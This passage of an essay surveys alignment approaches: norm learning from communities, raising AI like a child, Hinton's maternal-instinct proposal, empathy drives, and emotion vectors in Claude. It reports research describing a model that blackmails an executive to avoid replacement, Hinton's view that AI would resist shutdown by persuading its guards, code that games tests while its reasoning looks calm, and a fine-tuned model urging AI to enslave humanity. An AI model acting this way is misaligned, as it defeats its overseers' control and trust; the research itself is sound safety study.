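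Her case supports the argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* against treating preferences as the target of alignment. She values both her work and her mother, and has not yet decided what to do when they conflict. A machine that could represent an undecided preference could tell her what the job involves and how much care her mother is likely to need, and leave the choice to her.

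## Learning norms from a community

Most people at a bus stop would rather get on first, but they queue because the others expect it and would glare at anyone who pushed in. A machine that inferred people's tastes from their choices might conclude that they enjoy standing in line.

A norm is a shared rule of conduct, such as queuing, that a group upholds through approval and sanctions. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the rule, from a glare to a prison sentence. Raising a child consists largely of teaching norms, so a machine that could learn them from a community might pick up a good deal of morality without anyone writing it down.

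### How norms differ from habits and values

If everyone in an office drinks coffee at eleven, that is a habit. It becomes a norm once people mind when a newcomer has tea. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, identifies norms by the way people comply with them, enforce them, and comment on them, for instance by saying that something isn't done. A reply to her, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, asks whether compliance alone would be enough. Female fruit flies that watch other females mate come to prefer males of the same colour, and this preference can spread and become a local tradition. If no fly punishes another for choosing differently, the tradition is not a norm in the sense used here.

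Norms also differ from values. A man may wear a tie to work for thirty years without caring about ties. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that whether people follow a social norm depends on what others who matter to them do or approve of. If the man's colleagues gave up ties, he would too, but he wouldn't start beating his dog because his neighbours had started beating theirs. A machine that learned both rules from people's disapproval would still have to find out which one he would keep if others abandoned it.

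### How children learn norms

Children learn norms as they learn much else, by imitation, teaching, praise and blame. They also learn by watching other people get punished. If a girl sees her brother throw a pea at dinner and have to leave the table, she learns that throwing food is not allowed.

Children soon start enforcing norms themselves. Heyes cites studies in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet did something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds gave up something of their own to punish a person who had divided things unfairly between two others. By age nine, children in different cultures have different norms of fairness.

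A child can learn different lessons from the same example. If a girl's father takes off his shoes at the door, she may copy the action, or she may learn that he wants a clean floor. The difference would show if someone broke a glass in the hall and it became sensible to keep her shoes on. Blame can also teach different lessons. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a published conversation, the writer Scott Alexander describes a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child learns some combination of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and his behaviour at home may look the same either way.

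### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that people use rewards and punishments mainly to indicate which actions are right, and expect the learner to work out what they mean. People don't teach as if rewards were incentives and the learner should collect as many as it can.

In one example, a dog named Fido has an owner who wants him to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido understands her, he goes home, but if he only wants biscuits, he steps forward, then back, then forward again to get another one.

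Suppose the first three steps along the path earn half a point each, entering the house earns one point, and stepping back earns nothing. Going straight home earns 2.5 points. If Fido has ten steps before the lesson ends, he can first step forward and back three times, earning 1.5 points, and then go home for a total of 4. If the lesson never ends, he earns the most by never entering the house.

Ho and colleagues had 39 people give feedback to virtual dogs on a grid, ranging from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Thirty-six of them gave feedback that a reward-maximising dog could exploit by repeating a loop. One loop ran along the path and back through the garden. On average, a dog would have gained 1.2 points per lap, despite the punishments for entering the garden.

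In a later experiment, 180 people each trained a simulated dog, controlled by one of six programs, over ten simulated days. They could change their approach if the dog misbehaved. Four of the programs tried to maximise the feedback. The other two used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the trainer was trying to teach, much as an observer infers from a woman's smile whether she wanted a teapot. People managed to teach the whole task only to these two. The other four learned to stay on the path but kept collecting rewards there instead of going home. Results were similar when the screen showed a preschool child instead of a dog.

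In simulations, all six maximising programs eventually learned when the trainer rewarded only entering the house and punished steps into the garden or back along the path. Real dogs and children also have reasons to go home that the programs lacked, such as hunger. The experiment is still good evidence that the feedback people naturally give is a poor thing to maximise.

A learner can misinterpret feedback. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people mostly rewarded dogs for being on the path, whichever way the dogs were walking, although most of the 16 had said the goal was to reach the house. A learner could reasonably conclude from their praise that they only wanted it to keep off the flowers.

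Punishment seems to work in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. People can mistake a fine with no explanation for a fee that permits the behavior. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment promoted cooperation more effectively in a laboratory game when players could also send a message about the norm.

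Training on human feedback combines the two approaches. A reward model learns to interpret people's ratings, and the language model then learns to maximise the reward model's scores, so it can still exploit the reward model's errors. By contrast, the program that learned to play Mario from button presses looked only one action ahead, so it would never learn to step back to earn the same reward twice.

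### Programs that learn from one another

Several research groups have built small artificial societies to see what members learn. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI provides new insights into social learning* describes work by Natasha Jaques, then at Google Brain, in which programs moved around a grid looking for apples. Each program received a reward for apples and a bonus for influencing what the others did.

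The bonus depends on how much another agent's behaviour differs from what it would have been, on average, had the first agent acted otherwise. Suppose agent B heads for the orchard 90 per cent of the time if agent A moves and 10 per cent of the time if A stays still, and A is equally likely to do either. B's average is then 50 per cent. If A moves, a standard measure of the difference gives

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

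If B ignored A, B's chance of heading for the orchard would be 50 per cent whatever A did, and the bonus would be zero.

Agents with this bonus learned to cooperate, for example by signalling where the apples were. When Jaques let them send messages, they learned to send truthful ones, because an agent that sent false messages soon lost its influence. Agents that were more open to influence also tended to get more reward. But influence isn't always helpful, since an agent can also influence another by blocking its way. These agents were also honest because honesty brought them reward. The con artist who preyed on the widow would likewise tell the truth to people who could check his claims and stop listening to him.

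Jaques also worked on agents that choose whom to imitate. An agent that prefers red apples, for example, estimates how many it would get by acting like each of the other agents, and copies those whose behaviour would get it the most. This is a sensible way to learn to drive from many different drivers. But the agent keeps the preferences it started with, whereas a child also learns what to want from her family.

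Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied norms more directly in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents gathered several kinds of berries, including a poisonous one. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting their illness with the berry. They learned to avoid it more easily when other agents punished those that ate it, because the punishment came immediately.

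The researchers then added a taboo against a harmless berry. This "silly rule" made the group better off overall because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules, and agents learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce. I think this plausibly explains why a community might benefit from some pointless rules. It is also a reason to be cautious about having machines learn morality from sanctions, because the punishment for eating a harmless berry looks the same as the punishment for eating a poisonous one.

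In 2023, Vinitsky and colleagues gave agents access to a public record of every punishment in their group. Each agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. The researchers built in a motive to punish in line with the group, so that motive did not emerge on its own. Shared norms did emerge, and under some conditions they made the group better off.

Liu and colleagues tried something similar with language models the same year. In their simulated society, a model answered a question, other models criticised the answer, and the first model revised it. The researchers then trained a model on the records of these exchanges. It did better than models trained by existing methods, both on alignment tests and in human ratings. But the critics had learned their standards from human writing, so the society mostly passed on norms that people already had.

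Groups of language models can also form conventions that nobody taught them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that when models repeatedly interacted in pairs and earned points for choosing the same name, the whole population settled on one name. Populations developed a bias towards particular names even when the individual models had none, and a minority that kept using a different name could sometimes overturn the established choice. The choice of name is unimportant, but developers who test models one at a time could miss a norm that appears only when many of them interact.

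### Raising an AI like a child

In all these societies, the designers chose each agent's initial goals. Perhaps a machine could acquire better motives by growing up among people. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of imitating an adult's. Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) revives the idea. It criticizes developers for building "adult" systems from huge amounts of text, whereas children learn by trying things, making mistakes and being guided.

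The proposal is attractive because parents can bring up a decent person without a complete theory of ethics. They can also correct a child while she is too small to do much damage. A robot strong enough to overturn a car would need firm limits from its first day, but it could make its early mistakes in a simulation.

Nick Bostrom considers a version of this proposal, which he calls "value accretion", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People seem to start life with fairly simple preferences and with dispositions to acquire new ones from experience, as in Hibbard's example of babies who come to love their mothers. A machine with similar dispositions might acquire human values from human experiences. Bostrom worries that these dispositions may be complicated and hard to copy. A machine with a poor copy could have the same experiences a child has and still develop different final goals.

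Yudkowsky made a blunter objection in 2008 by retelling a story from an old science fiction programme. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry off the lever that makes it do this, and fit it to their own ship. This works in the programme, but in reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

Yudkowsky thinks loving parents are a lever of this kind. His argument goes roughly as follows:

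1. An organism that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it also has to detect the cold and respond.
2. Absorbing a culture is likewise a response to the environment, and depends on machinery that evolution built. Nobody can send a lizard to college.
3. People overlook this machinery because every child has it, while upbringings visibly vary.
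4. A machine has no such machinery unless someone builds it or training produces it.
5. So kindness towards a machine won't make it kind by itself.

He adds that the machinery doesn't just copy its input. Children who grow up hearing a broken mixture of languages turn it into a language with a proper grammar, and Soviet schooling failed to produce selfless workers. He thinks that if engineers knew how to build a machine that becomes kind when its parents are kind, they could more easily build one that is kind whatever its parents are like.

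His argument is convincing against the view that upbringing is enough. His last point is weaker, because a builder may not know which norms a machine will need in a particular household, and a machine that can learn them there then has an advantage. It is also unclear how much of what people use to learn norms is specific to norms. Many researchers hold that people inherit mechanisms specialised for learning rules and punishing those who break them. Heyes argues that people inherit only general learning processes, which many species share, and that children develop the rest through interacting with others. If she is right, engineers would have less to copy, but the general processes would still have to include something that makes other people's approval matter to the learner.

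### Human writing as an upbringing

When Yudkowsky wrote this, nobody had trained a machine on much of what humanity has written. A language model is now trained to predict such text, including how thousands of children in stories and memoirs responded when their parents scolded, comforted or neglected them. This training may therefore give the model a rough version of the mechanism that makes children respond to how their parents treat them.

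A 2025 experiment gives some support to this idea. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant put security flaws into people's code without telling them. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The training did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have responded to what the behaviour implied about the assistant's character, as a person might, and not just to the code.

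Language models learn from cruel people's writing as well as kind people's, so their conduct still depends on later training. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to see such models primarily as intelligent agents. In their view, a model is a new way of passing on what people have already worked out. A library does this too, and the question of whether it has learned good values doesn't arise. The comparison seems less apt once developers train a model to book flights and act for people, because its conduct then matters as well as its contents.

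Text is also an uneven record of norms. It contains a lot of what Heyes calls commentary, because people often write about who behaved badly, but few people write down unspoken disapproval, such as a glare at a bus stop. Text also preserves norms that people have abandoned. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a plan to teach robots norms from children's stories, and points out that even stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion.

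People can also learn conventions from much less evidence. *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can't Copy* (Levitt, 2026) describes experimental games in which people gathered just enough information to make a satisfactory guess about what others would do, and presents this as a difference between people and language models. This difference would matter most for new or local norms, such as how a particular family talks about a death.

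People who accept the comparison between AI and a child still disagree about who the parents are. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of a book by the computer scientist De Kai, accepts his view of AI as something to raise but says he is wrong about the parents. If the parents are everyone who ever wrote anything, they can't agree on how to raise an AI or notice when its upbringing goes wrong. A company that trains a model can do both, but nobody chose it to represent the community.

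### A community that accepts slavery

Suppose a machine learned norms perfectly in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1850. It would see people treat slaveholders with respect and punish anyone who helped a slave escape. Under a federal law passed that year, such help could bring six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. The machine would learn to hand fugitives over because it had learned the norm correctly.

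Asking everyone for their reaction might not change the result. In an imaginary town, 60 free people approve of slavery and 40 enslaved people object, but only one in ten of the enslaved people dares to object openly. If each reaction counts for one point, the machine records 60 − 4 = 56 points in favour. If everyone could speak safely, it would record 60 − 40 = 20, which still favours slavery. The machine would reject slavery if it gave enough extra weight to the people losing their freedom, but it couldn't learn to do so from the town's sanctions.

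Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn grows up in a slaveholding town and helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. He has learned his community's norms so thoroughly that he believes he is doing wrong and expects to go to hell. He helps anyway because he can't bring himself to betray Jim. His case suggests that a learner who cares about particular people has some protection against bad norms. But Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong, and he might have done nothing for a stranger.

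### Norms that conflict and people who cannot object

A dying man asks a hospital's AI assistant what is wrong with him. In his family's community, doctors tell the relatives first and let them decide how much to tell the patient. In the hospital staff's community, keeping a diagnosis from a patient is a serious wrong. If the assistant averages the two norms, it may tell him only part of the truth, which both communities would condemn.

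Oliveira and colleagues, who used a cooking game to teach programs generosity, argue that AI should adapt to its culture by observation, as a child does. This works well for greetings and table manners. It doesn't settle which culture's norm applies when deciding how much to tell a patient, especially if he has lived in both communities and wants to know. Communities do have norms for handling disagreement, such as letting a guest follow his own customs or asking the person most affected. A machine could learn those too, and asking the patient how much he wants to know seems clearly better than following the majority. But asking him already favours his wishes over his family's authority, and some families would reject it for that reason.

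In other cases, the machine can't ask those who are harmed. A pig can squeal when a farmer hurts it, but it can't shame him in front of his neighbours or explain what he did wrong. People who will live two hundred years from now can't react at all. If a fishing village approves of catching everything in the bay this year, the villagers' future great-grandchildren can't object, so a machine that learns from sanctions won't learn from them.

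Communities protect some who can't object. Many punish cruelty to animals, and some fishing villages have strict rules about leaving enough fish to breed. A machine that learned a community's norms would learn these protections, but only to the extent that living members already enforce them. It would learn that kicking a dog is shameful, but in many places it would also learn that keeping a sow in a crate too small to turn around in is ordinary farming.

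### Learning to criticise

The best reply to these cases is that communities also teach people how to criticise those communities. When a father tells his son that taking his sister's toy is unfair, the son learns a word he can use to criticise his father. American abolitionists criticised their whole country using principles it had taught. In an 1852 speech about the Fourth of July, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence, which his listeners had taught their own children, and condemned the country for betraying those principles.

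To tell a reformer from a criminal, a machine needs to learn from the reasons people give for their norms as well as from the sanctions. In 1835 a mob in Boston dragged the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison through the streets. A machine that had learned only from punishments would have inferred that he had done something very wrong. One that had also processed his arguments could identify that his opponents accepted many of his premises.

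Learning from human writing has an advantage over learning from a single town, because the writing includes the arguments of Douglass and Garrison as well as those of the slaveholders. Today's language models readily condemn slavery, but they learned from a record in which the abolitionists had already won, so this is weak evidence that they would have sided with Garrison in 1835. A better test would be to train a model only on writing from before abolition, then see whether it finds the inconsistency that Douglass pointed out and whether it still tells people who dislike hearing about it.

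Appealing to a community's own principles can also lead to worse norms. Slaveholders defended slavery in the name of property, which their critics valued too. A machine therefore needs a way to judge which principle should give way, and people who share the same upbringing often disagree about that. If a machine concludes that a norm is wrong, objecting openly would be safer than enforcing its own view. In slaveholding Charleston, a machine that only objected would have left people enslaved. But a machine that overrode its community whenever it was confident would also do so when it was wrong.

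## Building emotions or caring drives into AI

The approaches described so far use people's feelings, choices and sanctions as evidence for a machine to learn from, or as its reward. Another approach is to give the machine internal states of its own that serve some of the functions of human feelings. A mother gets up when her baby cries at night because she can't bear the noise, not because she has worked out what he would prefer. A machine with a similar drive might look after people even when nobody was rating it.

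### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton proposed such a drive in August 2025 at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas. He expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining control, because both help with almost any other goal. He also doubts that people can dominate machines much cleverer than themselves. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he says that an off switch would fail because the machine would persuade whoever guarded it not to use it. It might explain, for instance, that the electricity would stop and the world would starve. He therefore wants AI that cares about people more than it cares about itself. His argument goes roughly like this:

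1. A baby controls its mother, although she is far more intelligent. Hinton knows of no other case in which something so much less intelligent controls something more intelligent.
2. Evolution built the instincts that make this possible, and developers could build something similar into AI.
3. An AI with these instincts would not want to remove them, even if it could rewrite its own code.
4. It would use its abilities to serve our real interests.

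A baby controls his mother only in a narrow sense. His crying gets him fed, but she decides what he eats, where he lives and which doctor he sees. The comparison is good evidence that a weak being can do well in the care of a much more capable one, but not that it can stay in charge. Hinton largely accepts this, and says the heads of technology companies won't like a future in which they are the babies. According to Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li calls the mother-and-baby comparison the wrong way to frame the problem and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Hinton could ask both why a machine that no longer needed people would go on respecting or collaborating with them.

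One objection to the claim that developers could build such a drive comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured mothers who cared for their own young, because those young carried their genes. A ewe will often butt away a lamb that isn't hers. An AI shares no genes with us, so nothing equivalent would favour its caring about people. An observation by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* suggests a reply. He notes that parental drives also lead people and many other animals to protect helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. Developers can also select directly for care towards people, rather than wait for it to arise as a side effect.

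Both replies have some merit, but concern spills over unevenly. A family may spend thousands of pounds treating a sick kitten and still eat bacon. An AI whose concern for people was a by-product of some other drive might be just as selective.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to build the drive. Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that the technical method wasn't clear to him. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really". He repeated the proposal in Toronto in April 2026 and, according to BetaKit, called it "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still describes it as theoretical in October. The drive may still be possible. Developers can already train AI systems to behave well in familiar conditions, but Hinton's proposal requires a motive that survives in a machine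 nobody can overrule.

Hinton argues that a machine given maternal instincts would want to keep them, since most mothers would refuse to switch theirs off, knowing it would be bad for the baby. In Tenerife that October, he said that a mother may long to sleep while her child cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*).

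This argument is convincing if the machine cares about the baby. It fails if the machine only has an aversion to crying, because it could then relieve its discomfort by deleting the aversion, just as a person could by wearing earplugs. Hinton says both that a mother can't stand the sound of crying and that she genuinely cares. Developers who copied only the aversion would give the machine personal distress instead of concern for the baby.

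Even Hinton, quoted in Rogelberg (2025), *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, says only that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct". He expects the other AI mothers to restrain a rogue one. That would work better if the mothers had different makers, because machines with the same training might all go wrong in the same way. An AI could also lose the drive without deciding to, if later training gradually removed it.

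The last step in the argument is the claim that a motherly AI would serve our real interests. Mothers are sometimes right to overrule their children. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) draws on the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often go against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of what is good for them. An assistant that did this would send the man with chest pains to hospital, however much he wanted reassurance. But a mother may overrule her baby because he can't yet judge for himself, and that reason doesn't apply to a man of fifty who has thought about an operation and refused it.

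The best answer is that good mothers want their children to grow up. Rousse cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing autonomy instead of producing an outcome the caregiver has chosen. Hinton similarly argued on a slide in Toronto that AI should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Rousse worries that machines will do so much for us that we lose skills and also the capacity to care about things. Suppose a man's friend dies and he asks an AI to write to the widow. An AI that catered to him would write a lovely letter, but one that cared about him in Gopnik's sense might ask what he remembered about his friend and help him find his own words.

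Hinton's proposal also has a problem that he sees in other people's. He says that asking AI to align with human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people disagree. Caring about people doesn't resolve their conflicts either. A mother who loves both her children still has to decide who gets the last biscuit, and an AI mother would have to make such decisions for about eight billion people.

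### Empathy and submission as fixed objectives

LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of one he himself had advocated for years. In LeCun's "objective-driven AI", a system plans actions to achieve a goal but can take only those that satisfy fixed guardrails. These include empathy and submission to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. He compares the guardrails to the instincts and drives that evolution gave animals.

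For example, a kitchen robot asked to bring a knife might consider several arm movements and reject any that would swing the blade near a person. The robot applies this rule when choosing a movement, so it doesn't have to learn from people's distress. This is an advantage for rules that a sensor can check.

No sensor measures empathy, so someone would have to define it as a quantity that the machine can compute. This raises the same problem as Hibbard's plan to reward machines for smiles. LeCun's guardrails of submission and empathy can also conflict. If the man with chest pains orders the machine to say that he is fine, it cannot both obey him and show empathy by telling him the truth. Hinton also thinks a much cleverer machine would find a way around the submission guardrail.

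### Raising a network to bring water

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a small part of Hinton's idea in an artificial world. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his experiment, a "mother" network supervises a "child" network and then leaves. Two people, Anna and Béla, sometimes ask for water, and the child has to bring it within two steps. The child can also earn points on a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first.

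The child's care has three parts. The designer sets fixed grades for outcomes, with poisoning someone at 0, leaving a request unanswered at 0.2 and harmless outcomes at 1. The child learns to grade each available action by the worst harm it would have to accept now or later. A veto then blocks any action graded below 0.5, unless every available action is below 0.5.

Suppose the water is poisoned and there are two steps left. Handing it over scores 0. Playing on for one step does no immediate harm, but it scores 0.2 because the one remaining step would not be enough to replace the water and deliver it. Only replacing the water now avoids the veto.

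Balogh also compared the veto with softer rules, such as multiplying the value of each action by its grade. In a simplified example, helping is worth 3 points and has a grade of 1, while ignoring the request and playing the game has a grade of 0.2. The multiplying rule would favour the game once it was worth more than 15 points, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. The veto would rule out the game however many points it was worth, which is close to what Hinton wants when he says that AI should care more about us than about itself.

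In a combined test with water and speech, networks protected in this way said nothing harmful in 270 speech episodes and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. They kept their judgements as they continued learning. But Balogh supplied the list of harms and described each situation using 27 roles. The guarantee also holds only while nothing tampers with the veto or the rule that protects what the network has learned. He has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep the veto and the rule, which is the part of Hinton's argument that matters most for a machine able to rewrite itself.

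He also proves that if a learner's goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, relabelling which outcomes harm those people doesn't change what it learns. Such a learner's care for others would therefore have to come from something other than its own objective.

### Copying the human machinery

Children do acquire concern for others, and Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to find out how. Yudkowsky objects that loving parents are like a lever detached from its machine, so it is natural to look for the machinery, as Byrnes does. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, his sketch of the problem, divides the brain in two. A Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and learns about the world. A Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds drives that the genes specify, such as finding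 pain bad and food good when hungry. These drives work like the reward in reinforcement learning. Some are social and underlie compassion, friendship and a sense of justice.

Genes can't refer directly to what a person learns, which Byrnes calls a symbol grounding problem. No gene can specify in advance which brain cells will come to represent a learned thought such as "my friend is sad." A programmer would have the same problem if she had to write a reward for that thought before training a network, because she wouldn't know which of its billions of numbers would represent the friend. Byrnes proposes that the older parts of the brain have crude built-in detectors for things like faces and voices, and that thinking about a friend in pain also produces a faint version of the pain. The Steering Subsystem could then react to that combination without understanding the thought.

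He describes two of the resulting drives in later posts. Sympathy reward, described in *Social drives 1*, makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. It can produce kindness, but it can also lead to dehumanisation, because someone can stop the unpleasant feeling either by helping the sufferer or by ceasing to see him as a person. Approval reward makes it pleasant to be well thought of. A comment on *Social drives 2* argues that approval reward can keep people enforcing a norm but could not have made them start. Sympathy might explain why people first punished harmful acts, but not why they also punish one another for wearing the wrong clothes.

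The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that empathy could arise without any special drive. A system that has learned that its own pain is bad might extend the lesson to other people's pain because the situations are similar. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things. For example, a person can like feta and dislike tofu. If a system benefits from treating its own pain differently from other people's, it will probably come to do so with further learning.

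This theory is about the brain, and nobody has yet built a machine that tests it. Byrnes thinks working it out might provide tools for making advanced AI safe. Engineers would have to be selective, though, because the instincts he is studying also underlie spite.

### Machines with something to lose

Antonio Damasio, whose patients reasoned well but made bad decisions, thinks feelings begin with the body. Living things have to keep their temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and feelings let them sense how well they are doing this. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the robots would have their own physical condition to maintain.

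In their survey of artificial emotion, Li and colleagues describe a faintly similar case, in which iCub robots moved more cautiously and did less as their batteries ran down. Nobody had programmed anything labelled anxiety, and the robots behaved this way because running out of power threatened their tasks.

A robot built only to look after itself has no reason to look after anyone else. It might push a child aside to reach its charger, and it would have the interest in survival that worries Hinton. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that vulnerable machines also need affective empathy. They thought that giving machines only cognitive empathy, or only the outward signs of empathy, encourages sociopathic behaviour.

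Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man simulated part of this idea in their 2024 paper *Empathic coupling of homeostatic states for intrinsic prosociality*. Each agent had to keep its own internal state healthy. Some agents could observe their partner's state, while others had their own state coupled to it, so that a partner's distress made them worse off. Helping emerged only when the agents' states were coupled.

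A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the ideal energy level is 10, and an agent's discomfort is the square of its distance from 10. Ann has 9 units and Ben has 4, so her discomfort is 1 and his is 36. If she gives him 2 units, hers rises to 9 and his falls to 16. Knowing about his discomfort does not by itself give her a reason to share. But if half of his discomfort is added to hers, sharing benefits her by lowering her total from 1 + 18 = 19 to 9 + 8 = 17.

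The result supports the idea that knowing about distress and being moved by it are different things, at least in simple agents. However, the designers built in the coupling, and the agents could not switch it off. A cleverer agent might find it easier to break the coupling, or to avoid hungry partners, than to feed them. Batson had to rule out the same kind of escape in his experiments on sympathy.

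### Making "self" and "other" more alike

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried to build something like empathy into a language model without giving it a body. Seeing someone else in pain produces some of the same brain activity as being in pain. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) tested whether a similar overlap would make a model more honest.

The training uses pairs of sentences that are nearly identical, except that one is about the model and the other is about somebody else, such as a man named Bob. A program records the model's internal activity for each sentence and adjusts the model to reduce the difference:

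loss = average of (activity for "self" − activity for "other")²

In the main test, the model has a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another, and Bob, a burglar who wants to steal the expensive one, asks where to look. A 7-billion-parameter model misled him 73.6 per cent of the time before the training and 17.2 per cent afterwards. Two larger models misled him every time before the training, and 9.3 and 2.7 per cent of the time afterwards. The training did little harm to the models' general abilities.

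These reductions are large, but they may not reflect any reluctance to deceive Bob. The training makes a model treat questions about Bob more like questions about itself. When asked where Bob should look, it may answer as if it wanted the expensive object itself, and that answer happens to give the object's true location. It also isn't obvious that a caring person would tell a burglar where the laptop is.

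Too much overlap between self and other would also be bad for empathy. A doctor who isn't allergic to penicillin still has to remember that her patient is. And representing someone else as itself won't make a system concerned about them unless it is already concerned about itself. The method might still be useful against some kinds of deception, but the burglar test doesn't measure whether it produces any concern for Bob.

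### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Nobody set out to give language models drives of this kind. But a model that predicts human writing has to predict what frightened and jealous people do next, and it may then use the same machinery to produce its own replies. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such machinery in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked as follows:

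1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate".
2. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experienced it.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers.
4. For each emotion, they averaged this activity across its stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. What remained was an "emotion vector".

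Researchers can use an emotion vector to measure how active the pattern for an emotion is. They can also add the vector to the model's activity, which is called steering.

The measurements picked up more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number had changed. In another message, a user said he had had sharp chest pains for weeks but was sure they were nothing. Claude began its reply by saying that it needed to be direct and that such pains required proper attention. In this case and seven others, the "loving" vector became more active just as Claude's turn began. This doesn't show that the vector caused the good advice, but other experiments tested for causes.

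In one of them, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities and had Claude choose between them in pairs. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises the model's chance of choosing an activity over one that was equally rated from 50 to 77 per cent, and a loss of 303 lowers it to 15 per cent.

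Steering also affected more serious choices. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of such tests. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this rate to 72 per cent, while steering the other way reduced it to zero. The version that Anthropic released rarely resorts to blackmail.

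Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail.

"Desperate" had a similar effect on programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The model cheated more, writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, so a developer who read only the text would have missed the change.

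### What the vectors represent

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and do not claim that Claude feels anything. They also found no lasting mood, because the vectors track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. The "desperate" vector, for example, first became active when the model read the executive's frantic emails, and only later became active when the model considered its own position.

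Being able to read an emotion off a model's activity is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may reveal little beyond which words tend to go together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to identify the emotion in similar stories using only the average of standard numerical codes for their words. This method picked the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time, against about 8 per cent for guessing. But these averages cannot explain why steering changes what the model does.

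Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts that steering works but doubts that the vectors represent emotions. They may instead represent situations, such as being an agent that is running out of options, for which "desperate" is the nearest human word. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones reduced them. A vector for perfectionism, which isn't an emotion, also made the model more careful. In another test, the model's "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as it presented an incorrect proof.

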